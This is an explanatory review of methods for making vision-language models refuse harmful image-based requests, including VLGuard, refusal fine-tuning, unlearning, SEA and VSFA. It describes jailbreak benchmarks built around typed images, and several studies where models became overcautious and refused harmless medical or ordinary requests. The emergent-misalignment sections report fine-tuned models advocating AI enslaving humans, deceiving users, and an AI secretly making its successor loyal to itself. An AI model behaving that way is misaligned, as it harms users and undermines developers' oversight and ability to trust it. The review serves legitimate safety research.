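| ShieldCLIP | A separate safe or unsafe label for every generated caption and image | None |
| SAFE-Dict | A harm score for every concept, from a language model | None |

Three of the four rows have no labels on answers, but all the methods still use safety labels of some kind. The encoder methods also need large amounts of generated harmful material, including sexual and violent images. SAFE-Dict needs the least, because its instructions can be harmless and a single score covers every use of a concept, but that single score is also its main weakness.

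### The same knife in two requests

Suppose one user sends a photograph of a kitchen knife and asks how to dice an onion. Another sends the same photograph and asks how to frighten a neighbour with it. Both requests involve the same concept, a knife, so a model that decides by concept alone must either refuse both or answer both.

Changing LLaVA's image encoder can't solve this, because the encoder processes the picture without the question and produces the same vectors for both users. ShieldCLIP could still learn to treat a knife on a chopping board differently from a knife at someone's throat, since those are different pictures.

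SAFE-Dict works on activations that combine the image with the instruction, so it has more information to use. But its harm scores don't change with the situation. One of the printed instructions for the gasoline concept asks the robot to move a gasoline can away from a heater for safety, while one of the dangerous test instructions asks it to put a can of gasoline on a stove. Gasoline has the same harm score in both, so the filter could interfere with the robot while it is removing a hazard.

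Some harm also comes from combining ordinary objects. In another test, Wen and colleagues instruct the robot to put a metal mug in a microwave and close it. Raising the harm scores of mugs and microwaves might help the filter catch this instruction, but it would also make the filter more likely to interfere when the robot heats soup.

PSA-VLM handles this better in principle, because its head adds a warning that the language model can consider together with the question. The concept labels teach the model what is in the picture, while its earlier safety training helps it decide what to do. In practice, the model has little room for judgement, because the warnings generally instruct it to keep the risky content out of its answer, whatever the user wants to know. The head does receive the user's text, but its labels describe only the image, so training does little to teach it that the same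 image can be harmless with one question and dangerous with another. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the model sometimes refused harmless requests, and that they had no suitable data set for measuring this with images.

Teaching the difference directly requires labeling whole requests, such as the same question about two images, as in ContraSafe-VL, or different questions about the same knife. A developer could skip those labels if the language model already responded appropriately when given accurate information about what the picture showed. LLaVA-1.5-7B doesn't meet that condition, because it often complied with harmful requests written entirely in text.

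## Can a model become safer without any harmful examples?

LLaVA already refuses many harmful requests in plain text, so safety training may only need to extend those refusals to requests with images, without teaching the model what is harmful. Wang and colleagues tested this idea by first examining which features of VLGuard improve safety, then training models on data with no harmful content.

### Taking VLGuard apart

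VLGuard contains harmful pictures, harmless questions alongside harmful ones, and refusals that give reasons. Wang and colleagues removed or replaced these features one at a time. They fine-tuned four LLaVA models on each version, always mixed with 5,000 ordinary examples, and measured attack success rates:

| Training data | MM-SafetyBench, four models | FigStep, four models |
| --- | --- | --- |
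| None (models as released) | 96.07% to 100% | 99.80% to 100% |
| Full VLGuard | 0.12% to 0.36% | 0% |
| Harmless and harmful questions split into separate conversations | 0.18% to 0.36% | 0% |
| Harmless questions removed | 0.18% to 2.80% | 0% |
| Pictures replaced with random harmless ones | 0.06% to 0.24% | 0% for three models, 38.4% for one |
| Every refusal replaced with one fixed sentence | 0.12% to 0.71% | 0% |
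| Written reasons replaced with generated ones | 0.12% to 0.99% | 0% to 0.12% |

The exception is LLaVA-NeXT-Llama-3-8B, which still complied with 38.4% of FigStep requests after training with the replaced pictures. It refused 83.5% of harmful text questions both before and after this training. It may have learned less from this version than the other models did.

The results suggest that VLGuard's careful construction contributes little on these two tests. But nearly every version scores close to zero, so the tests wouldn't detect a feature that helps only with harder requests. Neither test measures whether a model can treat the same question differently depending on the picture, which is the purpose of contrastive pairs. The experiment also replaced the pictures but kept the harmful written requests, so it doesn't show on its own that a model can become safer without harmful examples.

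### Refusing harmless medical questions

Wang and colleagues randomly selected 2,000 conversations from LLaVA-Med, a collection of conversations about medical images. They took one question from each and replaced its answer with "I'm sorry, but I cannot assist with your request". Even a question about which organ a scan shows would get this refusal as its target answer. They mixed these examples with 5,000 ordinary ones from LLaVA's own training data, so refusals made up 28.57% of the total.

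For an image m, a question q and the refusal sentence r, the loss is

L = −log p(r | m, q) = −Σⱼ log p(rⱼ | m, q, r₁, …, rⱼ₋₁)

where rⱼ is the sentence's j-th token. Suppose the sentence had only three tokens, and the model gave them probabilities of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9. The loss would be about 2.63, and the first token alone would account for 2.30 of it. Most of what the model has to learn is to start refusing, since the rest of the sentence follows easily once it has begun.

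Wang and colleagues left the full stop and the end token (the marker a model produces to finish its answer) out of the target to limit overfitting. Including the end token would also teach the model to stop after this one sentence, whereas omitting it lets the model's earlier training determine what comes next. In one test, the user asked how to make the product named in a picture, which was chemical weapons. LLaVA-v1.5-7B produced the fixed sentence and then explained that developing such weapons is illegal, although none of the 2,000 refusals had included a reason.

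These are the results for that model:

| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | As released | VLGuard | Refusals of medical questions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attack success, MM-SafetyBench | 96.37% | 0.18% | 5.60% |
| Attack success, FigStep | 100% | 0% | 0.20% |
| Harmful text questions refused | 75.5% | 96.5% | 82.0% |
| Harmless text questions answered | 92.0% | 77.2% | 90.4% |
| Requests from LLaVA's own training data answered | 100% | 100% | 99.9% |
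| MMInstruct requests answered | 100% | 99.0% | 88.4% |

Three other models, including one from outside the LLaVA family, ended with attack success rates of 1.79% to 3.57% on MM-SafetyBench and 0% to 3.20% on FigStep.

The training also made the models refuse more harmless requests, as the last row shows. The trained model refused more than one in nine of the harmless requests in MMInstruct, a varied collection of instructions about images, and the 13-billion-parameter LLaVA refused one in seven. Wang and colleagues think many of the medical questions ask for a description of the image, so the models learned to refuse similar questions elsewhere. Yi-VL-6B, the model from outside the LLaVA family, also became less useful. Its accuracy on questions that blind people had asked about their photographs fell from 66.20% to 47.91%, compared with 59.32% after VLGuard training. The ordinary examples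 came from LLaVA's training data and may not have suited Yi-VL-6B.

The method also helped much less than VLGuard on harmful text-only questions, as one would expect if training on refusals restores the model's tendency to refuse without teaching it what is dangerous.

### How far to trust the numbers

Wang and colleagues counted refusals by matching phrases, and they trained the models to produce an apology that contains those phrases. A model that apologized and then gave the harmful instructions would still have been counted as refusing. The examples they print do continue as refusals, but there are only a few.

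The same method probably makes the untrained model look more harmful than it was, because it counts every answer without a refusal phrase as harmful. In *SEA*, Lu, Peng and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini judge LLaVA-v1.5-7B's answers on MM-SafetyBench. It rated 62.78% of answers unsafe in the version that combines a picture with written keywords, from which Wang and colleagues print examples. The two teams may not have used exactly the same requests, but perhaps a third of the answers counted in the original 96.37% weren't really harmful, and the improvement would still be large without them.

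I'm more worried about the layout of the tests. The FigStep examples show a numbered list with empty items and a typed instruction to fill them in, while many MM-SafetyBench requests mention a phrase at the bottom of the image. After training, LLaVA-v1.5-7B refused to complete a list of signs of arthritis. This counts as a success because the item belongs to FigStep, but I see little danger in it, and the model had just learned to refuse medical questions. The tests of harmless requests didn't use these layouts, so we can't tell whether the model recognises harm in such pictures or now refuses the layout itself.

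### The case for compliance bias

Wang and colleagues attribute their results to compliance bias, a tendency to answer any request that comes with an image. In their account, the model can still distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. Adding some refusals to the training data corrects the tendency, and the model's earlier safety training then determines which requests it refuses. A representation shift could still be involved, since the tendency must have some basis in the model's activations.

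Their main argument is that the model refuses harmful requests selectively. If it couldn't recognise harm, they reason, it would refuse all requests at about the rate in its training data. Since 28.57% of that data was refusals, attack success would fall only to about 70%, and accuracy on ordinary visual questions would drop by 15% to 20%. Instead, LLaVA-v1.5-7B refused almost all the attacks, and its accuracy on two visual tests changed by about two points or less.

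So the model refused selectively, but harm may not have been its only criterion. Medical scans look quite different from LLaVA's ordinary training pictures. The model could partly have learned to answer requests that resemble its ordinary data and refuse those that don't, which would lead it to refuse many attack images too. Its results on harmless requests fit this explanation. It answered 99.9% of those from its own training collection and 88.4% of those from MMInstruct.

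Wang and colleagues found further evidence for this when they took the questions to be refused from LLaVA's ordinary training data instead of the medical collection. The attack success rate fell less, and accuracy on science questions dropped by around 15%. If only the share of refusals mattered, changing their source should have made little difference. Unfamiliarity can't be the whole explanation either, because a model that refused everything unfamiliar would have failed the two visual tests.

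The share of refusals does seem to matter, though. Wang and colleagues also repeated LLaVA's visual instruction tuning with refusals mixed in from the start:

| Refusals added to instruction tuning | MM-SafetyBench attack success | FigStep attack success |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 96.36% | 100% |
| 2% | 58.93% | 99.40% |
| 5% | 60.12% | 99.80% |

Even the 2% version used about 13,000 refusals, more than six times as many as the later fine-tuning, and it did almost nothing against FigStep. Wang and colleagues conclude that refusals have to make up a large enough share of the data. The share may not be the only cause, because these runs trained all the language model's weights for one pass through the data, while the fine-tuning used LoRA for three passes. Either way, adding a small number of refusals after instruction tuning works better for a developer than mixing a larger number into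 the instruction data.

This method uses no harmful pictures, no harmful requests and no judgement about any individual example. It still uses safety labels in the sense that matters for VSFA, because using a refusal as the target answer trains the model how to behave. The labels take little effort to write, since the same sentence serves for all 2,000 examples, but they are all wrong as judgements about the medical questions, which are harmless.

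The method also depends on the model's existing refusals. It would not obviously help with the kite and the power lines, where a good answer needs a warning that the model has to work out from the picture. Some current models would not benefit either. Gemma-4-31B already refuses almost one in five harmless requests with an ordinary picture, and training it to refuse harmless questions would probably make that worse.

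### Using harmless requests to limit refusals

Harmless requests can also have the opposite role in training, as examples of when to answer. Shayegani and colleagues used them this way when they taught two models to refuse harmful requests to mark a place in a picture. Their method does need harmful examples, but not many. Depending on the version, the training data contained:

- 120 to 300 harmful requests with refusals, which Gemini 3.5 Flash had written from existing images and requests
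- 1,400 to 2,200 harmless requests, answered by the model itself before training
- 1,548 ordinary examples of finding objects in pictures, checked against the objects' known positions

Training a model on its own answers, which is called self-distillation, reinforces behavior the model should keep without introducing another model's style. Shayegani and colleagues gave each harmless request to the model before this training and kept the answer only if Gemini judged that the model had responded and identified the right target. To get suitable requests about people, they took questions that invite stereotypes, such as which of two people is the researcher, and added a sentence stating who does what. The model could then answer from the stated facts instead of from appearances.

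One version for Qwen3-VL-8B used just 120 harmful requests. It raised refusals of harmful marking requests from 9.7% to 96.5% on VLSU, and from 4.9% to 68.9% on a set of robot-safety requests unlike anything in the training data. When the team removed the harmless requests from the training set, the model refused nearly every harmful marking request, but it also refused every harmless one in the stereotype test, compared with 1.3% when training included harmless requests. It also refused 91.3% of the requests in MOSSBench, which are harmless but look dangerous, compared with 24.7% after training on the full set and 15.3% before training.

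The model therefore learned to refuse from the harmful requests, while the harmless ones kept it from refusing too broadly. Another version of the training data contained refusals only as ordinary written answers. Training on it lowered refusals of harmful marking requests from 9.7% to 1.8% on VLSU, from 15% to 0% in the test on stereotypes and from 4.9% to 3% on the robot-safety requests, even though the model refused more harmful requests for a written answer in two of the three tests. This limits how far the VLGuard ablation generalises. The content of the examples may matter little for a model that answers in words, but a model that learns to refuse when giving one kind of answer doesn't automatically refuse when giving another.

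### Unlearning with text alone

Chakraborty, Shayegani and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-Modal Safety Alignment*, kept the harmful content and removed the pictures. Everything a VLM processes passes through its language model, so they trained only that part, using text. Their method is a form of unlearning, which means training a model to make certain outputs less likely. The loss has three terms:

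L = −0.5 L_harm + L_refuse + L_keep

L_harm is the negative log probability of a known harmful answer. It is subtracted from the total, so training lowers the total by making this answer less likely. If the answer's probability falls from 0.5 to 0.05, L_harm rises from 0.69 to 3.00, and the total falls by about 1.15. L_refuse makes a fixed refusal more likely for the same request. L_keep penalises the model when its predictions for harmless questions move away from the original model's.

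The data were harmful requests and answers from PKU-SafeRLHF, a text collection, and harmless questions from a test of truthfulness. Measured with Llama Guard, the success rate of attacks on LLaVA-1.5-7B then fell from 75.69% to 7.52% on Jailbreak in Pieces, a set of image-based attacks, and from 37.5% to 1.79% on a sample of JailBreakV. Three volunteers who didn't know which model had written which answer reached similar conclusions. Accuracy on ordinary visual questions stayed at about 68%.

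Chakraborty and colleagues also tried unlearning with images, using FigStep, but the results were worse, at 28.47% and 21.03% on the same two tests, and training took 14.7 hours instead of 2.2. They conclude that adding images brings no benefit, but FigStep is a small collection with one kind of picture, while the text collection covers many kinds of harm. Ordinary fine-tuning on JailBreakV's more varied image attacks achieved 7.86% and 6.79%, almost as good as the text method. The experiment is better evidence for wide coverage than for leaving out images, and Chakraborty and colleagues also say that coverage matters more.

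The success of text-only unlearning seems to conflict with Zong and colleagues' results on FigStep and Hu and colleagues' on VLSBench, where text-only safety examples did little to make LLaVA safer. JailBreakV may explain part of the difference, because its typed text often reveals the harm. Jailbreak in Pieces is better evidence of transfer. In one of its requests, the text is only a question about how to make the objects in the picture, which are drug pipes.

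A follow-up, *One Modality to Forget Them All* (2026), found that unlearning transfers better from text to images than from images to text. It also warned that the resulting safety is often shallow.

### Pictures that only the model can read

Lu and colleagues tried to fill the gap in text-only training without collecting any pictures. Their method, SEA, makes synthetic embeddings, which are sets of numbers that replace an image encoder's output. A synthetic embedding only has to make the model respond as though it had received a picture of, say, a bomb, even if it doesn't look like anything to a person.

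SEA starts from a text collection of harmful requests and safe answers, and converts each request as follows:

1. GPT-4o-mini finds the harmful phrase and replaces it with "this product" or "this activity". A question about how to build a bomb becomes a question about how to build this product.
2. The software encodes a blank image to get a starting embedding, E.
3. It adjusts E, with the whole model frozen, until the model names the bomb when asked what product the image shows. A further question about the picture's style adds some variety.
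4. The finished embedding, the reworded request and the original safe answer form a new training example.

In step 3, the software looks for the E that minimises

L(E) = −½ [log p(a₁ | q₁, E) + log p(a₂ | q₂, E)]

where q₁ and a₁ are the question and desired answer about content, and q₂ and a₂ are those about style. This takes about 24 seconds per example for LLaVA on one consumer graphics card, or some 20 hours for the 3,000 examples the team used. When they asked about the content in different words, LLaVA still named it 87.76% of the time. For Qwen2-VL the figure was 69.52%.

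They compared SEA with text-only training on the same source data and with VLGuard:

| LLaVA-v1.5-7B | Attack success, text only | Attack success, picture with written keywords | General visual ability (MME score) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| As released | 46.50% | 62.78% | 1486 |
| VLGuard | 3.49% | 11.16% | 1304 |
| Fine-tuning on text | 7.78% | 37.69% | 1157 |
| Fine-tuning with SEA | 4.09% | 2.74% | 1114 |
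| DPO on text | 6.84% | 52.84% | 1433 |
| DPO with SEA | 7.27% | 23.20% | 1463 |

Text-only training left a large gap between requests with and without pictures, and the synthetic embeddings closed most of it. But the strongest version lost a quarter of the model's MME score. Lu and colleagues recommend the DPO version, which kept nearly all of the score but still complied with almost a quarter of the hardest requests.

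SEA may look better in this evaluation than it would in others because it rewrites requests in much the same way as MM-SafetyBench does, so its training examples resemble the test. The evaluation also has no harmless requests that look dangerous, and a model trained to refuse questions about "this product" might refuse too many of them.

The method's main advantage is that it also works where suitable recordings are scarce. On an audio model, fine-tuning with SEA reduced the average attack success rate from 20.18% to 2.26%, while fine-tuning on text alone reduced it to 11.93%. Results for a video model were even better, but they are harder to rely on because the paper gives two different sets of starting figures.

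### What each method needs

Only the method based on medical questions avoids harmful material altogether, and it still needs refusals. VSFA, from *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* (2026), uses no refusals but trains on neutral questions about threatening pictures.

| Method | Harmful or threatening images | Harmful text | Refusals or safe answers | Judgements about harm or acceptable answers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
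| VLGuard | 977 | Yes | Yes, with reasons | GPT-4V separates harmful from harmless and writes the answers |
| Refusals of medical questions (Wang and colleagues) | None | None | One fixed sentence, used 2,000 times | None for individual examples |
| Refusals with self-distilled harmless data (Shayegani and colleagues) | None required; the harm lies in the full request | 120 to 300 requests | One for each harmful request | Gemini writes the requests and checks the harmless answers |
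| Text-only unlearning (Chakraborty and colleagues) | None | Harmful requests and harmful answers | One fixed sentence | Labels from the text collection |
| SEA (Lu and colleagues) | Synthetic embeddings only | About 2,000 requests | Safe answers, or preference pairs for DPO | Labels from the text collection; GPT-4o-mini finds the harmful phrases |
| VSFA (*Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment*) | Yes | None | None | The choice of which subjects count as threats |

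## Why might pictures of threats make a model more careful?

VSFA's training data contain no refusals, only neutral questions and answers about threatening pictures, so its developers need some other reason to expect a model to refuse more harmful requests afterwards. The reasoning in *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* comes down to five steps:

1. Training on a narrow task can change a model's behaviour in unrelated situations. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, found that models trained to write insecure code also gave malicious advice on other subjects.
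2. Internal features that track character traits control this change. Researchers have found such persona features in the activations of several language models.
3. A model can take on the behaviour that its training data attribute to AI. Alexander Turner, a researcher at Google DeepMind, proposed this as an explanation for emergent misalignment.
4. Training data can pass on a trait without mentioning it. The evidence is subliminal learning, in which one model picks up another's preferences from data that seem unrelated to them.
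5. Threatening pictures imply vigilance and caution, so a model trained on them becomes more vigilant and cautious. The evidence for this is VSFA's own results.

Most earlier research is about text-only models that became worse. VSFA depends on the same mechanisms working with pictures and making a model better.

### Narrow training with broad effects

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security flaws and not to tell the user about them. In conversations unrelated to programming, the models then claimed that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice and acted deceptively. Researchers call this spread of bad behaviour emergent misalignment. It appeared in several models and was strongest in GPT-4o.

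In a talk with the same title, their colleague Owain Evans (2025) reported a stronger effect in GPT-4.1. He suggested that the training rewards malicious behaviour in one area while nothing rewards good behaviour elsewhere. If he is right, a data set that makes a model more careful should contain careful answers. VSFA's answers are neutral descriptions, so it isn't clear what in them would reward caution.

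According to Evans, the models also kept refusing harmful requests while expressing harmful views, so a model's apparent character and its refusals can change separately. A more cautious character therefore wouldn't necessarily change VSFA's main measure, which is how often a model complies with harmful requests.

Emergent misalignment can also occur in vision-language models. In *Narrow Fine-Tuning Erodes Safety Alignment in Vision-Language Agents*, Gulati and Raval (2026) fine-tuned Gemma 3 4B on 1,500 examples. Each example paired a photograph of a face with a question that invited a stereotype, usually a racial one, and an answer that gave it. They tested the model on 250 ordinary questions about everyday photographs and 150 text prompts on a range of subjects. Another model rated each answer from 0 (no misalignment) to 100, and the researchers kept the worst of three answers to each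 question.

Fine-tuning with a LoRA rank of 128 raised the average score on the questions with photographs from 1.37 to 70.71. The score on the text prompts after the same fine-tuning was 41.19. With a rank of 8, which trains far fewer parameters, the scores were 39.12 with photographs and 1.19 without them, so testing the rank-8 model on text alone would have missed nearly all the damage.

Some of the high scores seem to reflect a damaged model rather than malice. One fine-tuned model received 95 points for describing a skydiving scene that had nothing to do with the picture. Gulati and Raval report a score of 39.12 for a version in which only 10% of the training answers were harmful. Both the score and its margin of error, ±1.51, are identical to those of the rank-8 version, which was trained differently. One of the figures may be a copying error, so the claim that 10% is enough to do serious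 damage needs checking.

The harm in this experiment was in the answers the model learned to produce. At least 10% of the answers were harmful in every version, so the model was never trained on the same faces with only harmless answers. The experiment supports the idea that narrow training with images can have broad effects, but it can't show that images have such effects when the answers are neutral, as VSFA requires.

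### Finding character traits in activations

Researchers often look for character traits inside a model with a sparse autoencoder (SAE). This is a small network that breaks an activation into a few parts, chosen from a long list of possible parts called latents. For an activation h, one common type of SAE computes

z = TopK(W₁h + b₁)

ĥ = W₂z + b₂

The vector z has one number for each latent, usually many more numbers than h. TopK keeps the k largest and sets the rest to zero. The second line rebuilds the activation from the remaining latents, and training makes the rebuilt version, ĥ, as close to h as possible. Each column of W₂ is one latent's direction in the model's activations.

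Suppose an activation has two numbers, (3, 4), and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The SAE could rebuild it from (1, 0) and (0, 1), with values of 3 and 4, but it needs only one latent if it uses (0.6, 0.8) with a value of 5. The limit on active latents favours directions that capture a whole recurring pattern, and such a pattern may correspond to something a person can name.

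*SAFE-Dict* starts with a list of concepts and looks for a direction for each. An SAE finds its directions without labels. A name such as "toxic persona" is researchers' later interpretation of a latent, based, for example, on the texts that activate it most.

To test whether a latent affects behaviour, researchers use steering, which means adding or subtracting a direction while the model runs:

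h′ = h + αd

Here d is the latent's direction and α sets the strength. If adding d strengthens a trait and subtracting d weakens it, then d influences the trait and isn't just correlated with it. CMRM and JRS-Rem, which correct shifts caused by images, are also forms of steering, though neither uses an SAE.

VSFA's developers rely on *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), which used SAEs to trace the bad behaviour to a few latents. They say a toxic persona latent controlled the behaviour most strongly and could predict whether a model would become misaligned. They also cite Andy Arditi and Runjin Chen (2025), who found latents for traits such as toxicity and manipulation in two other models. In Llama-3.1-8B, all 10 relevant latents appeared in three separate fine-tuning runs. In Qwen2.5-7B, nine of 10 appeared in at least two runs. These results make it unlikely that persona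 features are peculiar to one model or training run.

Gulati and Raval tried steering on their misaligned vision-language model. To find a direction, c, they ran the same prompts through the model before and after the harmful fine-tuning and averaged the difference in activations:

c = average of (h_after − h_before)

Subtracting this direction at layer 20 lowered the misalignment score from 70.71 to 50.36, and adding half of it raised the score to 79.17. At layer 25, subtracting it at the strength that worked best for layer 20 left the score at 69.09, perhaps because the steering disrupted the answers. The direction clearly influences the behaviour but accounts for only part of the misalignment.

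They also found that ten directions captured 60% to 70% of the variation in the misaligned model's activations, and concluded that the misalignment is concentrated in a small part of the model's internal space. But they analysed the full activations rather than their difference from the original model's, so much of that variation could come from ordinary features that both versions share.

The VSFA paper defines a safety-oriented persona as the opposite of the toxic one, a set of internal features for vigilance, caution and refusing harmful requests. It argues that if toxic persona features exist in many models, safe ones should too. This is plausible, but the existence of toxic features doesn't imply it. Malice could have a single feature while refusing, warning and explaining depend on several unrelated ones. Even if a single feature controlled caution, training on threatening pictures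 might not activate it.

The developers also point out that fine-tuning on harmless examples can restore a misaligned model, which suggests that training can change personas in either direction. But when Gulati and Raval fine-tuned their model on about 2,000 harmless examples from BeaverTails-V, its score fell to 40.79, still far above the original 1.37.

A repair can also be less complete than it looks. In a summary of an interview about Evans's work, Qureshi describes a model trained on a mix of harmful seafood recipes and normal ones. The model behaved normally in general but became misaligned whenever a prompt mentioned the sea, even in an unrelated context. If caution spreads in the same way, a model trained on VSFA's pictures might be cautious mainly when a new picture resembles them.

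### Do models behave as their training data describe AI?

VSFA takes its name from the self-fulfilling prophecy, a term the sociologist Robert Merton introduced in 1948 for a belief that comes true because people act on it. If enough depositors believe a bank will fail, for example, they withdraw their money and the bank fails. Turner applied the idea to language models. A model learns from stories, articles and research papers how AI systems supposedly behave. When it answers as an AI, it may produce the behaviour it predicts from those texts. If the texts mostly describe AI that deceives people, the model may deceive people too, which is called self-fulfilling misalignment.

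Turner said this was still "pretty hypothetical" in Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) ran the best test so far in *Alignment Pretraining*. They pretrained language models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch and varied only the training material about AI. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text, before it is trained to follow instructions.

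For two of the models, they added synthetic documents that made up about 1% of the training text. These included news articles, research papers and science fiction about AI systems in difficult situations. The AI behaved badly in one set of documents and well in the other. For another model, they used a list of blocked terms to remove most of the existing discussion of AI.

They then gave the models 4,174 situations, each with a good and a bad course of action. In one, an AI designing its successor can either make it follow the developers' goals or secretly make it loyal to the AI's own values. Of these situations, 2,671 were like those in the added documents, and the other 1,503 were new, to test whether any effect carried over.

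| Share of bad choices after pretraining | Situations like those in the documents | New situations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary data | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

These results support Turner's idea. Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones. The documents about badly behaved AI raised the share of bad choices by six percentage points in familiar situations and had no effect in new ones.

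The results give VSFA less support. Turner's account predicts that a model will behave better if its training data show AI behaving well. VSFA's pictures mostly illustrate the risks of AI, with dark rooms, surveillance cameras and red warning signs. If such pictures work like documents about dangerous AI, they should make a model behave slightly worse or leave its behavior unchanged.

Many of the helpful documents did include danger, since they showed an AI considering a harmful action and then choosing a better one. The model could therefore learn both what the danger was and how an AI should respond to it. VSFA's pictures show only the danger. In a further experiment, Tice and colleagues rewrote public-domain fiction to include friendly AI characters, for instance by adding a cheerful AI companion to *Huckleberry Finn*. Training on these stories was far less effective than training on the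 documents about specific dilemmas, so a pleasant or menacing atmosphere may not be enough to make a model more careful.

Tice and colleagues found that a model trained on documents about badly behaved AI made fewer bad choices than one trained on ordinary data, after all their models had later received the same training in following instructions and refusing harmful requests. They suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make it easier for later training to correct. This may not support VSFA, because its models have usually had their safety training before they see the threatening pictures. Some of Tice and colleagues' other models saw the documents about badly behaved AI only near the end of pretraining, and in those the harm persisted after the later training.

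The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, doubts that descriptions of AI matter much. In *We aren't worried about misalignment as self-fulfilling prophecy*, it argues that later training has far more influence than pretraining, and that Claude 4 mostly behaves like the helpful assistant its developers trained it to be. Tice and colleagues' results partly counter this. When their prompt asked the finished models to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples made bad choices 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary data. But their later training was much simpler than a commercial model's, and they ran each version only once.

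Their questions also differ from VSFA's tests. They cover what an AI would do with its own power, while FigStep and MM-SafetyBench test whether it helps a user do harm. The later training covered many subjects, and its safety examples dealt mostly with misuse, such as requests for dangerous help. After that training, the model with the good examples made slightly more bad choices than before, which Tice and colleagues attribute to the mismatch between the two kinds of safety. If safety examples about misuse don't reliably improve an AI's choices about its own power, descriptions of good AI may not improve refusals either.

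### Traits that the data don't mention

VSFA's question-and-answer pairs avoid words such as "danger" and "risk", so any lesson about caution has to be implicit. The developers cite subliminal learning as evidence that a model can learn this way. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud, Le and colleagues gave a teacher model a trait, such as a fondness for owls, and had it write lists of numbers. A student model trained on those lists became fonder of owls, although the lists never mentioned them.

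Subliminal learning in Cloud and colleagues' sense probably can't explain VSFA, because they did not find the effect when the teacher and student came from different base models. The signal seems to depend on details that only closely related models share. GPT-4o-mini wrote VSFA's answers, while the models trained on them belong to the Qwen, LLaVA, Gemma and Llama families. The pictures came from another system, the image generator Doubao.

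GPT-4o-mini could still pass on a trait through ordinary imitation, because the trained models learn from its answers. If those answers have a measured, careful tone, the models may pick up some of it. The improvement would then come from the text, and similar answers about harmless pictures might have the same effect.

Another result from the research on emergent misalignment may be a better precedent. In *On Emergent Misalignment*, thezvi quotes the business professor Ethan Mollick, who noted that training on a list of "evil numbers" was apparently enough to make GPT-4o misaligned. The numbers are harmless in themselves, so their associations must have mattered, and VSFA also relies on associations. But GPT-4o learned to write the numbers, whereas VSFA's models learn only to describe threatening pictures, not to produce them.

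### The opposite of a weapon

The usual way to find a direction for a trait is to take the difference between a model's average activations on two opposite sets of examples, as ShiftDC did with safe and unsafe requests. VSFA's developers use only pictures of threats. Photographs of weapons could serve as the dangerous examples, but the developers argue that no pictures could serve as their opposite, because helpfulness and harmlessness are abstract and no object represents them. They conclude that methods requiring a contrast won't work, so they look for one that needs only threats.

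Nobody can photograph helpfulness in general, but a method can contrast behaviours without contrasting pictures. Gulati and Raval gave the same prompts to two versions of one model. Wei and colleagues compared harmful requests that a model had refused with others it had answered, and *VLM-Guard* took its direction from text questions. All three found directions that affected a vision-language model's behaviour without needing a picture of safety.

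Edited image pairs weaken the argument further. ContraSafe-VL can replace a rifle with a camera while keeping the question the same, so the opposite of a dangerous scene can be a similar scene without the danger. A photograph can also show caution directly, for example by showing a welder lowering a protective mask.

Averaging the difference over many of these pairs would probably give a direction for the presence of danger, which isn't the same as a tendency to refuse. Wei and colleagues found signs that LLaVA recognises some harmful requests and answers them anyway, so making the model more sensitive to danger might not be enough. Someone or something also has to judge which version of each picture is dangerous. VSFA avoids most of that judging, which is a better reason to use it than the claim that no contrast exists.

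The developers also considered instructing a model to be good, but warn that models may not trust a statement of good intentions. Still, a plain safety instruction helped LLaVA on VLSBench.

If no picture can represent caution, it is also unclear how pictures of threats would teach it. VSFA argues that a dark room or a warning sign calls for vigilance. This reasonably describes how people react, but a model would need to have already learned the connection, presumably from text, and the training would need to strengthen it.

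### Calm answers to alarming pictures

During fine-tuning, the model receives the picture and the question as inputs and learns to make the target answer more likely. In Tice and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, the model learned to predict the descriptions of AI themselves. VSFA's target answers describe frightening scenes in a factual tone without warnings, so the training directly rewards calm cooperation when the model is shown an alarming picture.

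VSFA could make a model less safe, because it adds 4,200 more examples of the kind that Wang and colleagues blame for LLaVA's compliance bias, all with threatening pictures. If they are right, the model should give more harmful answers after the training, or at best no fewer.

An improvement in safety could come from the fine-tuning itself. An earlier write-up of *Alignment Pretraining* reported that harmless fine-tuning partly undid the models' safety training. Models with negative descriptions of AI in their pretraining data became more misaligned, while those with only positive descriptions became more aligned. Further training can therefore change how safe a model is even when its content is unrelated to safety, and the direction of the change can depend on what the model learned in pretraining.

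VSFA could also help in a simpler way that doesn't involve a persona. To describe a threatening picture, the model has to connect image vectors with words such as "weapon" or "surveillance camera". With practice at this, it might more easily apply refusals learned from text when the danger is in the picture. Putting a picture into words can make a large difference, since LLaVA-v1.5-7B gave far fewer unsafe answers on VLSafe when a written caption replaced the picture.

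This explanation predicts that accurate descriptions of real weapons, drugs and forged documents would work at least as well as scenes of menacing AI. It also predicts little benefit when the harm is already in the typed text. If the persona explanation is right, the model should become more careful whether the harm is in the picture or the text, and also in conversations without any picture.

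## How is a model trained on threat-related images, and what were the results?

VSFA trains a model on menacing pictures paired with plain descriptions of what they show. Two commercial models generated the data, so nobody had to collect dangerous photographs, write refusals or label answers as safe. Qishun Yang and colleagues developed the method, released it in March 2026 and presented *Visual Self-Fulfilling Alignment* in July at ACL, a leading conference on language processing.

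### From research abstracts to pictures

The process starts with abstracts of research papers about AI safety. The software searches an online archive for ten terms, such as "AI control problem", "machine learning safety" and "AI alignment failure", and takes the abstracts of up to five papers for each term. This gives at most 50 abstracts, and probably fewer, because similar terms such as "AI safety alignment" and "AI alignment problem" are likely to return some of the same papers.

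GPT-4o-mini, a small language model from OpenAI, turns the abstracts into prompts for an image generator, using words such as "ominous" to set the mood. The software combines 12 visual styles (including photorealistic, cinematic and vintage) with 15 settings (including a laboratory, a home and the countryside), giving 180 combinations. The lighting and camera angle also vary. The image generator Doubao then creates 700 pictures, an average of at least 14 per abstract.

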